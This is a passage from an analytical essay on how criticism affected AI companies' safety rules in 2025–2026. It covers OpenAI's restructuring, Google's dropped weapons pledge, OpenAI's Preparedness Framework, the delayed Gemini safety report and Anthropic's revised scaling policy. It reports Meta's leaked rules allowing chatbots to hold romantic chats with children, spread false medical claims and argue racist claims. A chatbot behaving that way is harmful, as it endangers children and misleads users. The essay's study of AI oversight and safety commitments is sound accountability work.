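The mission no longer takes priority when the PBC decides on prices, products or partnerships, unless safety or security is at stake. The nonprofit also lost its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all. Under the new deal, Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including AGI models that an independent panel has verified (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*).

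The nonprofit's financial loss depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, when the company was valued at about $500 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old profit caps totaled about $272 billion, beyond which all profits would have gone to the nonprofit.

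If that estimate is right and OpenAI pays out $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received $28 billion under the old rules and gets $78 billion from its 26% stake under the new ones. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $728 billion under the old rules and gets $260 billion under the new ones. The break-even point is about $370 billion. This comparison leaves out the warrant, future dilution and the nonprofit's own capped stake. Mowshowitz thinks the estimate was too low, and a higher estimate would raise the break-even point. The nonprofit does better under the new rules if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse if OpenAI is enormously successful, which is the outcome the caps were designed for.

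The warrant, a right to receive more shares later, makes up for some of this. It pays out if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would value the company at over $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit would get. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would encourage the nonprofit to favour speed over caution. By OpenAI's description, only the price after 15 years matters, so the nonprofit gains nothing by reaching the target early, although it still has a financial reason to want the company to become very large.

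The California attorney general relied on OpenAI's representation that the restructuring was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit, and he could object later if that turned out to be false. The memorandum's terms do not include the 26% stake or the warrant, or guarantee the nonprofit any particular share.

### How critics and officials judged the outcome

Both attorneys general presented the result as a success. Jennings said "a long and intensive negotiation" had produced a structure that put safety and security first. The California Attorney General said his office had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose. Writing for OpenAI in *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) said that the company had made several changes after talking to the two offices, and that these changes had improved it. He emphasised the nonprofit's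 new wealth and its plan to spend $25 billion on health and on technical protection against AI risks.

The critics were divided, mostly over what to compare the result with. Not For Private Gain called it "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. Mowshowitz compared the deal to talking a mugger down to half your money. He estimated the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion, but was "reasonably happy" with its powers over safety, which were better than he had expected. Musk's lawyer rejected the whole agreement, saying the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" (Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025)).

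The critics have the better financial baseline because the nonprofit was entitled to the profits above the caps. OpenAI's December plan would have taken those profits away, but losing less than under that plan is still a loss. OpenAI's best reply is that the profits might never have existed without new investment. Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but sees no reason to lift the caps for existing investors. He also doubts that existing investors would have asked for their money back, since many had bought in at less than half the current valuation. His argument about refunds is persuasive, but OpenAI also needed further investment and was renegotiating its contract with Microsoft, whose own returns were capped.

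The argument over control depends more on the people involved. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued before the deal that the for-profit ran the nonprofit in practice, and wanted any payment to go to a new, independent charity. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, later called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try to assert itself in November 2023 by dismissing Altman, but it reinstated him within days after almost all the staff backed him. The agreements give the board clearer legal powers over safety, but if it used them against management, it would still need employees and investors to accept its decision.

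## 2025: criticism of changed rules at Google, Meta and OpenAI

The attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI's restructuring because the company needed their approval. But Google, Meta and OpenAI could write and revise their AI principles, chatbot rules and safety frameworks without outside approval, and in 2025 critics criticized all three over such documents. Meta deleted passages that a news agency had asked about. Google and OpenAI went ahead with revisions their critics disliked. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, disclosed more about its safety tests but did not adopt the rules that a group of British parliamentarians wanted.

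### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

The pledge that Google dropped in February 2025 had followed an open letter. By early April 2018, more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, about Project Maven. This Pentagon pilot programme used AI to interpret video and, according to The New York Times, could help to target drone strikes. In the letter, which the Guardian titled *We work for Google* (2018), the employees asked Pichai to cancel the project and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Academics backed them with a second letter in May.

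Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018. Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", he ruled out weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate international law and human rights. The privacy group EPIC says in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google also chose not to renew its Maven contract.

The employees had asked for more than Google's principles promised. The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2018), in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*, noted that Google would still work with the military. The weapons pledge covered technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, and the surveillance pledge covered only surveillance that violated international norms. The principles might therefore have allowed another project like Maven, which used software to label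 objects in drone footage.

This episode supports the new-text view better than the enforcement claim. The employees invoked Google's motto, "Don't be evil", but cited no earlier company rule on weapons. Google then wrote a narrower version of the rule they had requested.

Google deleted its whole list of ruled-out AI applications on 4 February 2025. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found that the list was still online on 30 January. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes the replacement, in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". The new text still mentions respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer rules out any application by name.

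Google did not draw attention to its deletion of language on weapons from its AI principles. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) used screenshots of the old page. Senator Ed Markey complained to Google that the closest its blog post came to mentioning the change was a vague line about pursuing AI "responsibly".

In the post, Google argued that democracies should lead in AI development. It also justified the change by saying that the technology had "evolved rapidly" since 2018, as quoted in Bicheno's *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others* (2025). Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) emphasised that the change came about two weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration.

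Google's pledge lasted almost six years and eight months. One case can't establish how long such clauses usually last, but this one suggests that they depend on pressure from employees and on how much the company gives up by keeping them. In 2018 the pledge helped to settle a dispute with thousands of employees. By 2025 that protest was long over, and keeping the pledge probably meant giving up more business, because Amazon and Microsoft had made no such promise and could take work that Google had ruled out. By contrast, Anthropic gives up very little by keeping its surviving promise on non-disparagement clauses.

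The employees had asked Google to enforce the policy, but they could not enforce it themselves. Critics in 2025 could quote an explicit written pledge, but Google did not restore it in the days that followed, unlike OpenAI, which had given way over its exit agreements. This counts against the enforcement claim, at least for promises that a company can withdraw on its own. The employees' other gain, Google's exit from Maven, did not depend on the pledge surviving.

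### Meta's rules for chatbots

Meta's rules for its chatbots were secret until 14 August 2025, when Reuters reported on a leaked copy. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long and defined which behaviours staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, quotes a rule that let chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Other passages let the chatbots generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

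Meta removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them and before the report came out. A spokesperson confirmed that the document was genuine but said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. It is hard to believe that the passages were a simple mistake, because Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, according to Reuters. The standards also said that some descriptions of children under 13 went too far, so someone had evidently considered what to allow.

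Meta told Reuters that it had not revised other passages the agency had raised, and it declined to supply the updated document. Jackson (2025), in *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children*, implied that Meta had also removed the passage about race, but outsiders could not check this without the new version. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found Meta's secrecy understandable but frustrating, because documents like this are among the best descriptions of how a company expects its chatbots to behave.

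The day after the report, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). He told Meta to preserve its records for a congressional investigation and complained that it had "made retractions only after this alarming content came to light".

Hawley acted quickly, but Meta had already deleted the passages, so his letter can't have caused the deletion. This is only partial evidence against the alerting view, because a journalist's questions can make a company expect official pressure before any official knows about the problem. Anyone at Meta who read the reporter's questions could have predicted a letter like Hawley's, and the company may have deleted the passages to have a better answer ready.

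Reuters was not holding Meta to an earlier promise either. If the spokesperson was right that the examples contradicted other Meta policies, deleting them brought the standards back into line with those policies. But Meta made that argument itself, after Reuters questioned it about the passages.

### OpenAI's clause on rival developers

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025, while the attorneys general were still reviewing the company's restructuring. Under the first version, OpenAI rated a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical, and could release the model only if every rating was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. The rule made no exception for competitors' actions.

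OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. A model with Critical capability could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

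The new version also has a section on "marginal risk", which drew much of the criticism. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
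- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI defends the clause by arguing that a less careful competitor limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. If a rival's model will tell anyone how to make a particular pathogen, OpenAI's refusals stop only the people who can't or don't use that model. OpenAI still faces all the drawbacks of refusing, including blocking legitimate research.

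The first condition is the difficult one, because a second unguarded model might be more capable than the first, easier to use, or still available after the authorities had shut the first one down. The people who judge whether the second model adds to the danger also have a commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and appoints the group's members. The board can reverse the decision.

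Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, saw the revision as part of an accelerating race to the bottom, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI cites the same danger as its reason for the third condition. The condition offers some protection, because if two developers both follow it, neither can let its safeguards drop below the other's. But if a third developer had a comparable model with weak safeguards, both could lower theirs to just above that developer's level.

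OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under its Preparedness Framework, saying it did not fit the framework's criteria, and moved it to other policies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unconvincing, pointing out that the first version's Critical threshold had covered a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, was more favourable in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He thought the new version had a more sensible structure and dealt better with the risk that a model used inside the company might misbehave. But he concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

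*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes OpenAI's revision to the company's own testing, outside experts and lessons from the field. In the framework, OpenAI also credits updated policies at other companies. A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 already contained a similar exception for rivals. This fits the coincidence view.

OpenAI did not withdraw the clause. *Path to Astra*, its assessment of a new model, still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the company's framework on 1 September 2026. OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework by then, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to a security incident and the new model's hacking ability, not to the critics of 2025.

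The critics could cite a stricter earlier text, as the enforcement claim recommends, but this made no difference. Unlike the nonprofit's charitable purpose, the 2023 framework gave officials no obvious grounds to act, and California had not yet passed SB 53. The Safety and Security Committee could still use its power over releases to refuse a reduction under the clause, but only if its members were willing.

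### The late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to test models before deploying them, to be open with the public about the testing, and to disclose how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics thought Google had broken the Seoul commitments and an earlier promise to the US government.

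Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that a model card, a document detailing safety tests, would come with the production launch. But by then Google had offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, TIME reported. Google published a model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document and reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in the model's abilities in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

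Press coverage may have led Google to publish the model card sooner. But Doshi had promised one before Nolan and Kahn's article appeared, so the card's release is weak evidence that criticism worked.

In July a British parliamentarian asked the government whether Google had kept its Seoul commitments. The technology minister Feryal Clark (2025) replied in a written answer headed *Google* that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements. She welcomed a recent Google safety framework and announced no action.

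On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians sent an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed their representatives to ask for signatures. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) demands that Google treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timeline for safety reports on all future models, and state for each release which governments and independent bodies tested it and when.

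The signatories had a good case on outside testers, because Google had promised to disclose the testers' role and had not done so clearly. Their case on the delay was weaker, because the passages they quoted from the commitments set no deadline for publication. They also complained of a "minimal" model card without mentioning the 17-page update published four months earlier. Their first two demands would have added new text to fill gaps in the commitments, so the letter only partly fits the enforcement claim.

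A spokesperson told TIME that Google was "fulfilling our public commitments". The company named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and confirmed that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But it had given the institute the model only after the release, which supported part of the signatories' complaint.

No written rule is known to have changed. Google's reply to TIME did not include a new definition of deployment or a timeline. Google did name the testers, a small change in practice that partly met the third demand, but it did so for only one model and in a statement to a magazine.

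Elon Musk's xAI had a worse record than Google. TIME noted that xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4, launched in July, and that OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the group had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London. He had little faith in promises like the one his letter invoked and wanted "real regulation" instead.

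### Secrecy, cost and officials

| Case | Could outsiders read the text? | Cost to the company of giving way | Was an official ready to act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Principles | Yes | Possible military and security work | A senator objected but could not compel a change | Google removed the pledge and did not quickly restore it |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Only after a leak | Low | Yes, but Meta acted first | Meta deleted the passages on romance with children |
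| OpenAI's clause on rivals | Yes | Less freedom to respond to competitors | No | OpenAI kept the clause |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety report | The commitments, but not all the details of testing | Low for one report, higher for a fixed timeline | A minister took no action | Google disclosed more but adopted no new rule |

Meta's rules were the only secret text of the four, and Meta was the only company to delete what its critics objected to. OpenAI's exit agreements had also been secret, and OpenAI dropped them about as quickly. A company that publishes a revision has usually prepared its reasons and decided that it can tolerate the criticism, whereas Meta had to defend rules it had never expected to explain. But journalists lead with the worst passages of a leaked document, so criticism may change secret rules less often than these cases suggest. Meta said it kept other passages that Reuters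 had asked about.

How much each company had to give up explains much of the same pattern. Meta lost little by deleting passages that almost nobody would defend, while Google and OpenAI would have given up commercial freedom. But companies don't always make even small concessions. Google had already tested Gemini and could have published the results sooner. Committing to a fixed timeline would have been a bigger concession, because a late report could then delay a release.

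The role of officials is harder to judge. Google and OpenAI did not give in where nobody with the power to compel them took up the criticism, as the alerting view predicts. Meta gave in before any official is known to have acted, so its case is a counterexample unless expecting an official to react counts as alerting. If it does, the alerting view becomes much harder to test, because almost any embarrassing report about a large company might attract an official's attention.

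## 2026: Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that it would not train or deploy a dangerous model before it had safeguards to match. Critics could quote the old promise word for word, as Google's critics had a year earlier, but neither company restored its promise. In the new policy, Anthropic mostly promised to publish information such as safety goals and risk reports, so the policy relies on publicity to restrain the company. Its first serious test came in November.

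### The policy from 2023 to 2025

When Anthropic wrote the first RSP in September 2023, language models were little more than chat programs, and the company wanted rules for dangers that did not exist yet. Anthropic (2026) describes these rules as if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to define them later.

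These commitments implied that Anthropic would have to pause if a capability arrived before the safeguards did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" any model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also treats the early policy as a commitment to pause.

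Anthropic had loosened several details of its safety policy before 2026. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below.

The most criticised of these edits was version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, which narrowed the ASL-3 rules against theft of a model. The previous version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers Anthropic promised to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time later that month. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before having to meet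 it.

Anthropic called the edit minor. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been equally so when Anthropic wrote the standard in 2024, so the approaching deadline probably explains why the company acted on it in May 2025.

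### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose AI can greatly accelerate AI research make a strong case that neither a hostile state nor malicious employees, including the chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic wrote of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

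The company's own plans are more modest. They include security research and a central log of AI development work, which AI systems will search for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic sets out its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its progress in public. It describes these goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and can change them, although it promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to reach it.

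Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify it. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. An outside reviewer has to examine a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, using its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

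A duty to delay survives in two situations, both of which depend on competitors:

- Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that case. It must then delay as needed to match their overall level of safety.

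If three developers are close to building a highly capable model and one of Anthropic's rivals has weak safeguards, Anthropic has no duty to delay. The first duty does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and the second does not apply if even one rival is careless. A close race with at least one careless developer is fairly likely.

### The broken promise and the case for breaking it

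The most damaging criticism of version 3.0 concerns trust, and it holds even if the old policy was a mistake. Someone deciding whether to work at Anthropic, or a legislator deciding whether voluntary rules were enough, could reasonably have counted on the promise to pause. If a company withdraws a promise when it starts to limit what the company can do, people have less reason to believe the next one. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes a version of this argument in which the old RSP was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its word.

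Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, answered this criticism in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the policy had always allowed revisions and had included a specific warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter quoted an earlier description of if-then commitments as promises to delay development "if needed" until safeguards were ready. The commenter conceded that this did not explicitly mention a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to read it as depending on what rivals did.

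Karnofsky is right about the text, since Anthropic had written an exception for rivals into a footnote in 2024. But the opening lines of version 2.2 stated the commitment without any exception. Anthropic presumably gained some trust from readers who took those lines at face value, so it bears some responsibility for their disappointment.

Anthropic's main defence is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

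How convincing this is depends on how others would respond to a pause. If rivals and governments ignored it, Anthropic would give up its influence for nothing. But a leading company that stopped work because it could not make its next model safe would give unusually strong evidence of danger. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would create that kind of alarm, and in February it complained that they had not. But it had never tried a pause, and it dropped the promise in anticipation of a situation that it acknowledged had "not yet arisen".

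Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had envisaged might be impossible for any company to achieve alone, and the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would easily comply, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose. An openly weaker policy is better than that, and GovAI also preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice. However, GovAI worried that other developers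 would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

This case counts against the enforcement claim. The old promise was public, specific and recent, and critics quoted it, but Anthropic might have lost its position among the leading developers by keeping it. No official is known to have objected in time. Anthropic attributed the change to competition and a political climate hostile to regulation, which supports the coincidence view.

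### Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei

The dispute resumed in October 2026, after the press published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on 19 October that the company's response to criticism of the bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his list of nine things that made him doubt what sort of company Anthropic was. The fifth was version 3.0, which Calvin described as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. Others included $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research.

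Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length two days later. He thanked Calvin for his scrutiny and conceded that the company could have handled three of the nine items better, including the draft bill, but he defended the change to the RSP as necessary for flexibility. He also listed nine decisions that had cost the company money and, in his view, made AI safer. For example, Anthropic first had its Mythos models in February but held them back from general release until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. He estimated that the delay had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

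The Mythos delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes wait when no rule requires it, since version 3.0 has no threshold for hacking ability. It also weakens the case for dropping the old promise, because the company gave up part of its lead and remained among the leading developers. But Calvin was asking about written commitments, and outsiders can't tell from a record of good decisions what Anthropic will do when it would lose more by waiting. Amodei's reply got more than 800,000 views within hours, but the text of the policy stayed the same.

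### Four sets of edits

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the company's update page record the changes, but rarely who wanted them.

| Version | Change | Reason Anthropic gave | Did it answer critics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Explicit freedom to pause when the policy does not require it | Readers found the wording unclear | Yes, but it created no duty |
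| 3.1 (2 April) | New definition of the AI research threshold | Readers found the wording unclear | Yes |
| 3.2 (29 April) | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve reviewers | None | Possibly |
| 3.3 (26 May) | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | A better match with the threat | No sign of it |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Stricter test for the AI research threshold | Issues raised in discussion | Unclear |
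| 3.4 (8 July) | Fully unredacted reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Sensitive information and the company's growth | No, it reduced scrutiny |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Duty to disclose that redactions exist | None, though Anthropic already did this | Possibly |

Version 3.1 offers the only direct evidence that outsiders influenced the text. Anthropic wrote that after version 3.0 came out, "readers noted two areas" where the policy could be clearer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations the policy does not cover. By its own account, Anthropic had always been free to do this. Critics wanted an obligation to pause, but the addition only confirms that Anthropic may pause and promises that it would consider doing so, which is a very hard promise to break.

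The same version included a change that the update page did not mention. Under version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" had to look for weaknesses in each risk report. By version 3.4, Anthropic promised only to solicit internal feedback. In its changelog, Anthropic dates the change in how it uses such feedback to April. No critic is known to have asked for the weaker requirement.

The Trust's new powers are more substantial. Under version 3.0, Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about the choice of reviewers, but now it needs the Trust's approval. The Trust can also request a review of any risk report, even if no model has crossed a threshold, though that review can be private. These changes partly address GovAI's complaint that the new reports relied largely on self-reporting, but it is only an inference that such complaints led to them.

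Sharing unredacted reports with fewer employees undermines the policy's own safeguard, because Anthropic relies on employees who have seen the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. Two hundred is still a lot of people to keep a secret, and the company has real reasons to protect research methods that rivals could copy. But the rule does not specify how Anthropic must choose the 200, and staff who see a lightly redacted version may not know what is missing.

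The threshold for AI-accelerated research changed twice. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose doubling progress, which is harder to achieve. For example, if AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and efficiency, doubling progress means an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year.

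Under version 3.1 and later, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it can "observe or expect" double the normal rate of progress, plausibly in large part because of AI. In July, it added the requirement that progress be double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much, as well as double the rate it would expect without much help from AI. Further acceleration must now also seem likely, whereas before it only had to be possible.

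Anthropic said that it wanted to detect runaway acceleration, and that AI might only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes. The distinction is sensible, but it is still awkward for a company to make a threshold harder to cross as the company approaches it, especially when crossing it could require an outside review.

### The November test

The new design works only if outsiders learn enough from Anthropic's publications to criticise it. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers of the public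 report could not tell how close Anthropic thought it was to its threshold.

They found out because Anthropic had given METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

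METR published a broader assessment the same day. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, measured by an index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

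Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold was still open to dispute, as a rough calculation shows. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.18. The actual rate was then about 1.6 times the rate without AI, and the threshold requires a factor of two. At 2.8, the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives just over two. This assumes that the effects are additive, and METR's 80% was a guess, but a company relying only on observed progress could have defended a finding that it had not crossed the threshold.

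Five days after METR's reports, Anthropic instead disclosed that it had met the threshold, in the amended S-1 securities filing for its planned stock market listing. The words "or expect" in the policy were decisive, because Anthropic based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

This modestly supports the enforcement claim. METR could ask a precise question because Anthropic had written down a precise threshold, and the company soon gave a franker answer. But Anthropic may already have been preparing to announce the finding, and it also had reason to be careful in a securities filing because investors can sue over misleading statements.

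Outsiders still could not check most of the evidence. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason for secrecy if faster AI research is the danger, but it leaves the public without much of the evidence most useful for judging the risk. National media such as Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), could report METR's conclusion but not test it.

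In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had examined another part of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed that review but did neither. Unless the Trust asked for a review, the policy did not require Anthropic to commission either one, because Anthropic had not yet declared any model highly capable. Anthropic makes that declaration itself, so it also decides when the declaration makes outside review compulsory.

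### What the policy required next

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Its next risk report is due between November 2026 and February 2027. If the report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must see nearly all of it and publish an assessment, including whether the redactions were reasonable. It is unclear whether this requirement applies yet, because Anthropic based its finding on future models, and a current model counts as highly capable only if the company concludes that the model crosses the threshold.

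The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its recommendations for the industry, but the company does not have to meet them. Anthropic would have to delay only in either of two situations involving competitors, and neither clearly applies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's findings are consistent with what OpenAI has been reporting, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no rival was close. Under version 2.2, by contrast, if AI progress had accelerated dramatically, Anthropic would have needed matching safeguards before it could continue.

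On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had nevertheless postponed its next system's pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He presented the delay as voluntary and said that no incident had prompted it. METR's findings may have contributed, but Amodei had already called in September for the industry to slow down.

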